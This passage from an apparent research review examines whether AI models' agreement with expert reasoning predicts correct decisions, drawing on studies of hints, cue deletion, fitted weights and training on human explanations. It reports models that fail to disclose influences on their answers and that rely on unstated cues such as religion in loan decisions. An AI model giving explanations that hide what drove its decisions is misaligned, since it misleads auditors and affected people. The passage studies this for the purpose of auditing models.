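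Later studies tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

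Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 influenced cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

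A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 influenced cases from the same data and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Studies of agreement often have only the final text, as with GPT-5.4's legal assessments, and these models disclosed what had influenced them less often there than in their reasoning.

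These hint tests provide little evidence about correct decisions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* used misleading hints and counted a model as influenced only when it gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Hints are also an unusual kind of evidence, and a model that hides a hint may still report honestly which symptoms it considered.

Tests that delete evidence are closer to ordinary decisions. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting clinical concepts a model had cited changed its answer 39.8% of the time when the answer had been wrong, but only 21.2% of the time when it had been right. They suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

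A less worrying explanation is that deleting one concept cannot distinguish a concept the model ignored from one it used alongside other sufficient evidence. If fever and low blood pressure would each be enough for a diagnosis of sepsis, deleting either leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. Easy questions probably contain more redundant evidence, and models get more of them right. MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer after 3.5% of deletions on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. An unsure model may also change its answer when asked again, whatever the researchers deleted, which would make its wrong answers seem to depend on the deleted concepts more than they do.

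*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) uses a more informative score for a similar test on medical questions. The score is the share of step deletions that turn a right answer wrong minus the share that turn a wrong answer right. A positive score suggests that the steps helped the model, although the test would still count a redundant step as unnecessary.

Models can also be wrong about how much a piece of evidence matters. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models what changes to a case would alter their prediction, such as lower blood pressure in a patient at risk of heart disease. The proposed changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models typically proposed one too small to alter the prediction.

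The best evidence that self-reports can be accurate comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which trained GPT-4o on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters. Each character had random weights on five attributes, so "Macbeth", choosing a flat, might prefer low ceilings. The training data never stated these weights. When asked in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute, the model gave reports that correlated at 0.54 with the weights fitted to its choices, and at 0.74 after further training on accurate reports about other characters. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, so common sense cannot explain the result.

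Models can therefore learn to report their priorities fairly well. But the reports described general priorities for a type of choice, while an auditor usually wants to know why the model made one particular decision.

### Stated and fitted weights in conflict

In their credit study, Weller and Barkett found a conflict between the importance labels and the fitted weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled an applicant's foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases. But according to the fitted weights, the five models relied on this cue slightly less than the bank did. Its share of the weights averaged 0.11 for the models, compared with 0.13 for the bank.

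The average hides a change in Claude's share, which was 0.15 before any guidance, higher than the bank's, and fell to 0.03 after Weller and Barkett described the bank's priorities. They do not specify whether the labels accompanied the guided or the unguided decisions. If the labels come from the guided decisions, Claude called the cue highly important while hardly using it. If they come from the unguided ones, the conflict is much weaker, because 0.15 is close to the bank's share for ordinary cues such as housing (0.16) and time in a job (0.17).

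They trust the fitted weights in such a conflict and call them the "behavioral ground truth". They argue that a model can cite all the right cues while giving weight to others, and so pass an audit of its explanations alone. Fitted weights depend on the model's decisions across hundreds of cases, not on what it wrote about them.

The objection is that a regression only approximates the process behind the decisions. Weller and Barkett accept much of this, acknowledging that the weights omit uncoded cues and interactions, and that high similarity is a proxy for a shared decision process, not direct evidence of one. The approximation can be so poor that Judges A and B have identical weights but reach opposite decisions in half their cases.

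Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested the two kinds of evidence directly. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices. On new pairs, the regression predicted the model's choice 80.4% of the time, but the attribute with the greatest fitted influence matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

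Many of these mismatches were close calls. The model's answer differed from the regression's in 42% of cases in the quarter where the two most influential attributes were closest in influence, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

In 314 cases, the regression identified a different attribute from the one the model named. For these cases, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute and asked the model to choose again. The model changed its choice in 59.2% of cases when they removed the attribute the regression had identified, and in 36.0% when they removed the one the model had named. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar results, with changes in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases respectively.

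Fitted weights were clearly the better guide in this test, but its design favored them. The researchers generated the options, so the attributes were not correlated as they are in real court or loan files, and the model saw only the four attributes in the regression. Even so, removing the attribute that the regression had identified left the choice unchanged in about two in five cases.

### Changing one cue at a time

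Changing one cue and keeping the rest of the case fixed can settle questions that a regression leaves open. In the example of two correlated cues, changing only the first would change the first judge's score but not the second's. Changing the delay separately for detained and free applicants would show how Judges A and B differ. These experiments also give results for individual decisions, which are necessary for studying the case-level relation.

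Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran experiments of this kind on seven models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one of them. The researchers looked for factors that significantly shifted a model's decisions but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

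Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.8 points more often if they seemed proficient in English and 4.4 points more often if they wrote formally, usually without citing either as a reason.

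Both of Claude's explanations in that pair would look like ordinary credit reasoning to a loan officer and could score well for agreement with experts. But the hidden effects on loans were no larger than six percentage points, so they do not show that the financial reasons were generally a pretence.

Such experiments can test only the factors that someone thinks of, and it is hard to change one thing in a realistic text without changing others. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate factors for this reason. Redundant evidence remains a problem, because a model that would refuse a loan on either of two grounds will still refuse it when only one is removed. To detect this, researchers would also have to change cues in pairs, and 45 cues make 990 pairs.

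Changing one cue at a time would be practical in the Article 6 study because the cases are already lists of coded cues. Reversing each of the 45 cues in each of the 1,000 cases would take 45,000 extra decisions per model. Nobody can rerun the court's decisions, so the court's priorities would still have to be estimated from fitted weights. Researchers could ask human rights lawyers to decide altered versions of real cases, but that would reveal the lawyers' priorities, which may differ from the court's.

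## Whether the relation holds across models, case by case and when agreement is raised

An organisation that chooses between models by their agreement with experts assumes that models which agree more are also more accurate. One that trusts a particular decision because its reasoning agrees with an expert's assumes that a model is more likely to be correct in the cases where it agrees. Training a model to reason more like an expert depends on whether raising agreement also raises accuracy.

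### How the claims come apart

Three invented models show how agreement can predict accuracy across models without predicting it case by case.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions whose reasoning agrees with experts | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy overall | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy when the reasoning agrees | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy when it does not | 85% | 70% | 55% |

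Across the three models, agreement and accuracy are perfectly correlated, so a hospital could safely use agreement to choose Model A. But a doctor using Model A would learn nothing about whether the model was right in a particular case by checking if its explanation resembled an expert's, because the model is right 85% of the time either way.

Pooling the decisions would hide this. If each model made 100 decisions, 114 of the 150 with agreement would be correct (76%), compared with 96 of the 150 without it (64%). The gap appears only because most of the decisions with agreement come from Model A and most of those without it come from Model C. Researchers who combine several models' outputs therefore need to compare decisions within each model.

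Even if a model is right more often in cases where it agrees with expert reasoning, that would not show that raising agreement makes it more accurate. Suppose half of a model's cases are easy and half are hard. The model agrees with expert reasoning in 90% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones. It is right in 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, whether or not it agrees. Overall, it is right 86% of the time when it agrees and 64% when it doesn't, so a doctor could treat disagreement as a warning sign. But training the model to agree in every hard case would leave its accuracy on those cases at 60%.

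### How precise the correlations are

Neither the correlation of 0.85 in the Article 6 cases nor the one of 0.08 in the freedom-of-expression cases is as precise as its number of data points suggests. The usual way to estimate the margin of error for a correlation *r* from *n* independent points is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), and convert the two results back. For the freedom-of-expression cases, *r* is 0.08 and *n* is 60, so *z* is 0.08 and the margin is 0.26, which gives the 95% interval of about −0.18 to 0.33 mentioned earlier.

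However, the 60 outputs came from only 22 cases, and changing the instructions changed whether GPT-5.4's prediction was correct in at most one case. A second output from the same case therefore adds almost no information about what makes a prediction correct. With 22 independent points, the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.49. The Article 6 study has a similar problem because it takes three points from each model.

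The table shows both calculations. It includes a correlation from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), in which researchers graded the visible reasoning of 17 models as they requested tests and diagnosed patients.

| | Correlation | Interval if every point is independent | Interval if only models or cases are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6 (30 points, 10 models) | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.93 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
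| Clinical reasoning (17 models) | 0.56 | 0.11 to 0.82 | 0.11 to 0.82 |
| Johannesburg (3,033 outputs, 300 cases) | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Freedom of expression (60 outputs, 22 cases) | 0.08 | −0.18 to 0.33 | −0.35 to 0.49 |

The intervals are approximate and account only for chance variation. The Johannesburg correlation is precise, but its main weakness is that the same jury scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning, which a larger sample would not fix.

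The clinical study supports a moderate model-level relation. It used an adapted version of R-IDEA, a scoring scheme for clinical reasoning, so it measured the general quality of the reasoning and not its similarity to one expert's. Average scores ranged from 6.45 for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.58 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-OSS 120B departed from the trend, with a reasoning score of 8.90, above the average of 8.22, but an accuracy of 56.4%, below the median. The researchers had to exclude the GPT-5 and Gemini models because they provide only summaries of their reasoning.

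Ranking models by their use of evidence can also reverse their order by accuracy. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to request the findings that would distinguish one illness from another. A Gemini model diagnosed 49.36% of cases correctly and scored 42.52% for the quality of its evidence. Another model had the highest evidence score, 54.30%, but diagnosed 46.15% of cases correctly.

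### What can hide a case-level relation

Besides the small number of cases, three features of the freedom-of-expression study could make a real relation look weak.

The three law students did not rate the outputs consistently. Raina and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09 for comprehensiveness, on a scale where 1 means that raters match perfectly and 0 means that they match only as often as chance would produce. Random error in ratings weakens any correlation with them. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students has a reliability of

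3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23,

and the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √0.23, or about 0.48. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as 0.19. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the researchers also averaged the scores over four steps of the court's test.

Raina and colleagues reply that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and that alpha is low only because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5. This defends the average scores well but not the correlation, because a correlation depends on differences between outputs, and the students did not consistently agree on those differences.

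Bunched scores lower the measured correlation even when the raters are perfect. GPT-5.4 rarely produced a poor analysis, so the study could compare good analyses only with slightly better ones. A correlation of 0.4 across analyses of every quality would fall to about 0.21 in a sample with half the spread in scores.

The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model can often be right without good reasoning. Suppose a model reasons well in half its cases and is always right in those, but always answers "violation" in the rest. If violations make up half of all cases, the model is right 50% of the time without good reasoning, and the correlation between good reasoning and correctness is 0.58. If violations make up 77%, it is right 77% of the time without good reasoning, and the correlation falls to 0.36. Rating errors of the size just described would reduce the correlation further,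 to about 0.17, which is too close to 0.08 for this study to distinguish the two.

GPT-5.4 was also wrong in only four or five of the 22 cases under each set of instructions. The average reasoning score of 4.20 for wrong predictions therefore comes from a few cases that the students rated several times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, researchers would need about 194 independent cases, preferably split evenly between violations and non-violations.

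### From agreement to the probability of a correct decision

Many studies report how often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning. In an early example, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. Nine physicians then checked its explanations against the official ones.

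Explanations for correct answers contained a flaw in 35.5% of cases. Mistakes in describing the image were the most common (27.2%), followed by mistakes in reasoning (12.4%) and in medical knowledge (8.9%). In one case, the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause.

Jin and colleagues report flawed explanations for 35.5% of the correct answers but give no matching figure for the 38 wrong answers, so their results don't show whether an answer with a sound explanation is more likely to be correct. If 35.5% of the wrong answers also had flawed explanations, about 82% of answers would be correct whether or not their explanations were flawed. If about 90% of the wrong answers had them, 96% of the answers with sound explanations would be correct, compared with 64% of the others.

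The same calculation applies to agreement. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 800 right, and its reasoning agrees with that of experts in 70% of the correct decisions and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning agrees | 560 | 60 | 90% |
| Reasoning does not agree | 240 | 140 | 63% |

A user who knew only the model's overall accuracy would give each decision an 80% chance of being correct. Finding agreement raises this to about 90%, and finding none lowers it to 63%. Now suppose agreement appears in 60% of the wrong decisions instead of 30%.

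| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning agrees | 560 | 120 | 82% |
| Reasoning does not agree | 240 | 80 | 75% |

Agreement now barely helps predict whether a decision is correct. In both tables, 30% of the correct decisions lack expert reasoning, so readers could not distinguish the two situations from this share alone.

The general rule uses odds, the number of correct decisions for every wrong one. Finding agreement multiplies the odds by the share of correct decisions that show agreement, divided by the share of wrong decisions that show it. In the first table, odds of 4 to 1 become 4 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 9.3 to 1. In the second, they become only 4.7 to 1.

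In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) examined 100 explanations that GPT-4 had written for diagnostic questions. They found false logic in 65% of the explanations with wrong answers but only 18% of those with correct ones. GPT-4's accuracy was about 78% with the best prompts. At that accuracy, these shares imply that an answer would be correct about 89% of the time if its explanation contained no false logic and about 50% of the time if it did. This is evidence of a useful case-level relation, although it concerns whether the reasoning was valid, not whether it agreed with expert reasoning. If the reviewers knew the right answers, they may also have looked harder for errors in the explanations with wrong ones.

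### The same verdict for different reasons

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with clinicians' on a much larger scale. Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM (a version of Llama with medical training) judged whether each of 1,821 chatbot answers to patients left out anything important for safety, using several scoring schemes. Clinicians' assessments were the standard for both the verdicts and the reasons. GPT-5 Mini then compared the omissions each model named with those the clinician named.

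In one case, the clinician and the model both judged an answer about weightlifting during pregnancy to be incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model's reason was that it did not list the symptoms and conditions that should make a woman stop exercising.

| Model's verdict | Clinician's verdict | Number | How the model's reasons compared |
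|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Incomplete | 8,725 | 24.6% full overlap, 45.2% partial, 30.2% none |
| Complete | Complete | 6,211 | 49.4% full overlap, 49.3% none |
| Incomplete | Complete | 3,440 | About 80% no overlap |
| Complete | Incomplete | 8,759 | 49–77% missed the clinician's concern entirely, depending on the scoring scheme |

When a model correctly judged an answer incomplete, it named all of the clinician's concerns only about a quarter of the time. A system that rewrote answers to fix the omissions a model named would therefore often fix the wrong ones.

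The table also seems to show a strong case-level relation, but much of it is automatic. Among the verdicts of "incomplete", about 90% were correct when the model's reasons overlapped at least partly with the clinician's, compared with about 49% when they did not. But a clinician who considers an answer complete has named few or no omissions, so when a model wrongly calls that answer incomplete, its reasons have almost nothing to overlap with. Similarly, a model that wrongly calls an answer complete has usually missed the omission that made the clinician call it incomplete.

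The measure of overlap was lenient in another way, because it counted how many of the clinician's concerns the model found and ignored any others it added. A model could therefore raise its score by listing as many omissions as possible. The models also performed poorly at the task. Their AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing, if we exclude one circular combination of scheme and data. Many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that matched a clinician's verdict by luck to match the clinician's reasons too. More accurate models might show more overlap.

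### Asking a model to reason like an expert

The most direct test of whether agreement improves decisions is to raise agreement and measure whether accuracy changes. The easiest way to raise it is to change the model's instructions.

Savage and colleagues wrote four prompts that imitated ways clinicians think. One asked for a list of possible diagnoses to narrow down, a second for an explanation of the underlying physiology, a third for probabilities to update with each finding, and a fourth for associations between symptoms and diseases. They compared these with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step, using questions from the US medical licensing exam without the multiple-choice options.

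| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 46% | 76% |
| Associating symptoms with diseases | 48% | 77% |
| Explaining the physiology | 40% | 78% |
| Listing possible diagnoses | 38% | 78% |
| Updating probabilities | 42% | 72% |

None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy, and two made the older model significantly worse. On harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 answered 34% correctly when asked to list possible diagnoses and 38% with the ordinary prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reason in a way that doesn't benefit from clinicians' methods, that it may have reached an answer first and then written its explanation in the requested style, or that the questions may not have contained enough information for it to do better.

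Raina and colleagues got a similar result with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. The expert's instructions improved its legal analysis but not its predictions. The Article 6 study gives the relation more support. Describing the court's priorities brought some models' weights much closer to the court's, and the lens model equation implies that accuracy should rise if the models apply those weights consistently. Weller and Barkett plot accuracy under all three conditions but do not report how much each model's accuracy changed as its similarity to the court changed. In their credit study, the same kind of description left accuracy near chance.

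### Removing misleading cues

Developers can also raise agreement by preventing a model from using evidence that experts consider irrelevant. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found several such cues in a dataset of about 11,000 cases. The dataset included applications that the court had rejected on procedural grounds, labelled "no violation". The facts of these cases nearly always began with a standard sentence about the applicant and their lawyer, and their paragraph numbers were lower. A model could therefore predict many outcomes from the numbering or from the word "represented".

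The researchers removed the paragraph numbers and asked an expert on the court to identify other misleading words. They then used adversarial training against three misleading cues: the respondent country, the length of the text and the words the expert had identified. In this method, a second network is trained to predict a cue from the model's internal representation of the case, and the representation is adjusted so that this prediction fails while the main prediction still succeeds.

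Agreement here is the share of the model's *n* highest-scoring paragraphs that an expert also marked, where *n* is the number of paragraphs the expert marked in that case. F1 measures the accuracy of the predictions. Both scores are out of 100.

| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 39.1 | 44.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
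| Which articles did the state violate? | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Which of the invoked articles did it violate? | 41.4 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

Agreement rose by about four to six points on every task, while accuracy rose slightly on two tasks and fell slightly on two. Even after training, agreement was only about six to nine points higher than choosing paragraphs at random would give, so the models' reasoning was never very similar to the expert's.

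The benefit of removing the cues appeared when the data changed. When the test cases had no paragraph numbers, the original model's F1 score on the first task fell from 81.2 to 51.2, while a model trained without the numbers scored 82.7. This supports the argument that models relying on irrelevant evidence will fail in new conditions. But removing the numbers had raised agreement only from 29.7 to 31.5, so an auditor comparing the two agreement scores would have had little reason to expect the original model's F1 score to fall so far.

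### Training on human explanations

A more ambitious method trains a model on the passages that people consider important. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective,

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × explanation loss,

where the explanation loss measures how far the model's highlighted words differ from the human ones and *λ* controls how much that matters.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this on film reviews whose highlights reflected ordinary human judgement, not expertise. They trained a small language model on short reviews, then tested it on similar reviews and on four collections from other sources, including Yelp and Amazon. Each result is an average over 15 training runs.

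When the researchers applied the penalty to the attention weights in the model's top layer, agreement measured by those weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100, but agreement measured by a separate attribution method barely changed. The model had apparently learned to produce human-like highlights in the penalized layer while still relying on much the same words. To change what the model relied on, the researchers had to use a measure that covers all the layers and push the explanation loss close to its minimum.

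| Training | Agreement by the separate method | F1 on familiar reviews | Average F1 on the four other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human highlights | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on the top layer | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Forced agreement across all layers | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

The version that did slightly better on other collections had barely increased its reliance on the highlighted words, while the version that did rely on them more was less accurate everywhere. The separately trained models with more agreement also did no better on the other collections. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on human-highlighted words does not seem to cause the improvement on unfamiliar data. Accuracy may have fallen because words outside the highlights also carry information about a reviewer's opinion.

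Hate speech detection shows a mild version of the same trade-off. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), training on human highlights raised agreement by about 1.1% and lowered accuracy on familiar posts by 0.8%, but improved performance on a different collection by 0.47%. Another setting improved performance on the different collection by 1.32% but lowered it on familiar posts by 3.64%. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes similarly mixed results in earlier work. Performance improved by 0.4% to 3% on three familiar tasks in one study, but did not reliably improve on unfamiliar data in another.

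Training on expert standards has worked better with a newer generation of models. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), five psychiatry experts wrote criteria for clinical accuracy, clarity and logical order. The researchers trained a reward model to apply these criteria, then used its scores to train small Qwen3 models. On 1,737 difficult psychiatry questions, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 28.3% to 32.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. These gains were one to three percentage points larger than those from standard reinforcement learning. Senior medical students averaged 30.9% accuracy.

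These gains may have causes other than better reasoning. The reward partly favoured correct answers directly, because its criterion for clinical accuracy penalises wrong diagnoses and treatments. The trained models also got a largely different set of questions right than before training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the correlation between which questions it got right before and after training was near zero, which implies that roughly 400 wrong answers became right and 300 right answers became wrong.

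Three clinicians compared the larger model's explanations from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Their scores for clinical accuracy rose by an average of 2.18 points when a wrong answer became right, and fell when a right answer became wrong. Explanations and answers tended to improve or worsen together, though partly because a wrong answer is itself a clinical error. When the answer was wrong both times, scores still rose by 0.42 points for clinical accuracy and 0.91 for clarity, so training also made the explanations for wrong answers clearer.

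## Whether experts are right and whether other sound reasoning exists

Agreement with expert reasoning should make a model's decision more likely to be correct if experts weigh the evidence well and few other ways of reasoning lead to the right answer. Otherwise, a model may repeat the experts' mistakes, or it may reason differently and still be right. A study that uses experts' rulings as its answer key cannot detect expert error, so most of the evidence on expert error comes from tasks where a later outcome or an independent test shows whether the experts were right.

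### How well experts weigh evidence

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis covers 249 judgement tasks from 86 papers. The averages given earlier come from their 2007 draft, which draws on almost 320,000 individual judgements. In that draft, the match between the judges' weighting of the cues and the best weighting averaged 0.81. The median was 0.91, so a minority of tasks with very poor matching pulled the average down.

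Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Every field study had more than three cues, and so do most legal, medical and credit cases.

Professional experience did not clearly help. Experts had an average match of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for novices, but the experts faced less predictable tasks and seemed to use more information that the regressions missed. After adjusting for these differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant gap between experts and novices in matching or accuracy, although experts applied their weights more consistently. Seeing how past judgements had turned out did not reliably improve later ones. Judges improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the truth, which a loan officer or a doctor rarely learns directly.

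If experts' weighted sums correlate at 0.68 with the best ones, agreement with experts is a weak guide to whether a model is correct. For example, if a model's weighted sums correlate at 0.8 with the experts', the rule of correlations used earlier allows their correlation with the best ones to be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.98. Averages such as 0.68 may be too low, however. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* points out that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error, which usually makes correlations look weaker than they are.

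### Models that beat the experts they imitate

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a regression to the judgements of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality-test profiles to decide whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that in 26 cases the regression predicted the patients' psychiatric diagnoses better than the psychologist whose judgements it was fitted to.

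A regression always gives the same answer for the same cues, while a psychologist's answer may change because they are tired or still thinking about the previous patient. In the lens model equation, replacing a judge with a regression raises consistency to 1 but removes whatever the judge knew beyond the weighted cues. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages suggest that this usually improves accuracy. The judges' answers correlated at 0.55 with the truth, and applying their own weights with perfect consistency would have raised the correlation to 0.64.

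A language model could therefore give each factor the same weight as an expert does and still be more accurate than the expert. When the two disagreed on a yes-or-no question, exactly one would be right, and in most cases it would be the model.

Regressions that imitated loan officers predicted bankruptcy better than most of the officers did, but only after the financial data were rescaled. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, slightly more than the 72% for regressions fitted to their judgements. Many of the ratios had a few extreme values, so Goldberg rescaled them and fitted new regressions. For 72% of the officers, the new regression was more accurate than the officer.

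Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding evidence but bad at combining it. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

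If Dawes is right, agreement about which evidence matters is worth more than agreement about how to weight it. The expert criteria in T-FIX mostly concern which evidence to use, whereas the fitted weights in the Article 6 study also reflect how the court combined the evidence.

### Experts who disagree with one another

"Expert reasoning" often comes from one person or one panel, and another might have reasoned differently. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in international human rights law to mark the facts that supported the outcome of European Court of Human Rights cases. The two agreed only weakly. Most of their disagreements arose because the task did not fully specify the legal context, so they may have been answering slightly different questions. The models in the study also showed limited agreement with the specialists.

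Weak agreement between experts limits what any study can find. If two lawyers mark largely different paragraphs, a model that matches one of them perfectly will score badly against the other, so its score depends partly on which lawyer the researchers hired. Averaging several experts' markings reduces this noise, but it also hides real differences, because two lawyers may each have a complete argument while the average of their markings supports neither.

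Experts sometimes disagree with the answer key as well. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) used 123 questions from the Spanish examination for specialist medical training, with physicians' published commentaries. The physician's answer differed from the official one on 15 (12%) of them. The researchers dropped those questions when they compared reasoning, which makes the comparison cleaner but removes the cases that could show whether models are right to disagree with the physician.

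### The senior panels in Johannesburg

Some of the specialists' diagnoses may have been wrong in VALID, the hospital study that reported a correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis and reasoning scores. Bassett and colleagues chose 20 cases, ten in internal medicine and ten in paediatrics, in which the original panels had differed most from the models' consensus. The two most senior panels then made new diagnoses after seeing both the original panels' and the models' diagnoses.

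The jury of language models scored everyone from 1 to 5 against the senior panels' answers. The diagnosis counted for 40% of the score, the patient's safety for 40% and the list of alternative diagnoses for 20%.

| | Average score | Probability of being better than the original panels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.29 | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.22 | 97.4% |
| o3 | 3.09 | 90.0% |
| Original specialist panels | 2.57 | |
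| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.48 | 39.8% |
| Ward doctors | 2.25 | 15.0% |

Nine of the ten models scored above the original panels, but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did so with a probability above 95%. Claude 4.1 Opus was 0.03 points ahead. Bassett and colleagues infer that many of the models' apparent failures in these cases may have been the panels' mistakes.

The result is weak evidence of how often the panels were wrong in general, because the researchers picked the cases where an error by the panel was most likely. Even if the panels had been wrong in all 20 and right in the other 280, their error rate would have been under 7%. Seeing the models' diagnoses may also have swayed the senior doctors. The nine models' opinions were not independent, because the models tended to do well or badly on the same cases. The jury might also have preferred answers written by language models to notes written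 by doctors. Bassett and colleagues found that jurors did not favour their own model's diagnoses, but that does not rule out a shared preference for machine-written text.

Errors by the panels can inflate the correlation between agreement and correctness. Suppose a panel misses a case of tuberculosis that a model identifies. The model's diagnosis and explanation both score badly against the panel's, so the case seems to show poor reasoning leading to a wrong answer. If the answer key had the right diagnosis, the case would show a correct decision whose reasoning disagreed with the panel's.

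Bassett and colleagues could measure this effect in the 20 disputed cases by comparing the models' explanations with the original panels' reasoning and the models' diagnoses with the senior panels' conclusions. Different experts would then supply the two standards. These cases are too few and too unusual to estimate the relation for ordinary patients, but they would show how much the 0.85 depends on using the same panel to judge both explanations and diagnoses.

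### Why different weights can work equally well

A model may predict well without weighing the evidence as experts do, even when the experts weigh it as well as anyone could. Dawes showed that quite different weights can predict almost equally well, as long as each cue counts in the right direction.

Suppose three cues predict an outcome, the best weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the resulting weighted sum correlates at 0.50 with the outcome. The table shows how other weights perform. In the last column, each pair of cues correlates at 0.5, as related symptoms or financial ratios often do.

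| Weights | Cosine similarity to the best weights | Correlation with the outcome, unrelated cues | Correlation with the outcome, related cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| −3, 2, 1 | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.08 |

When cues are related, weighting them equally barely weakens the prediction. Even reversing their order of importance lowers the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.46, because a case that scores high on one cue tends to score high on the others. But counting the most important cue in the wrong direction makes the prediction useless.

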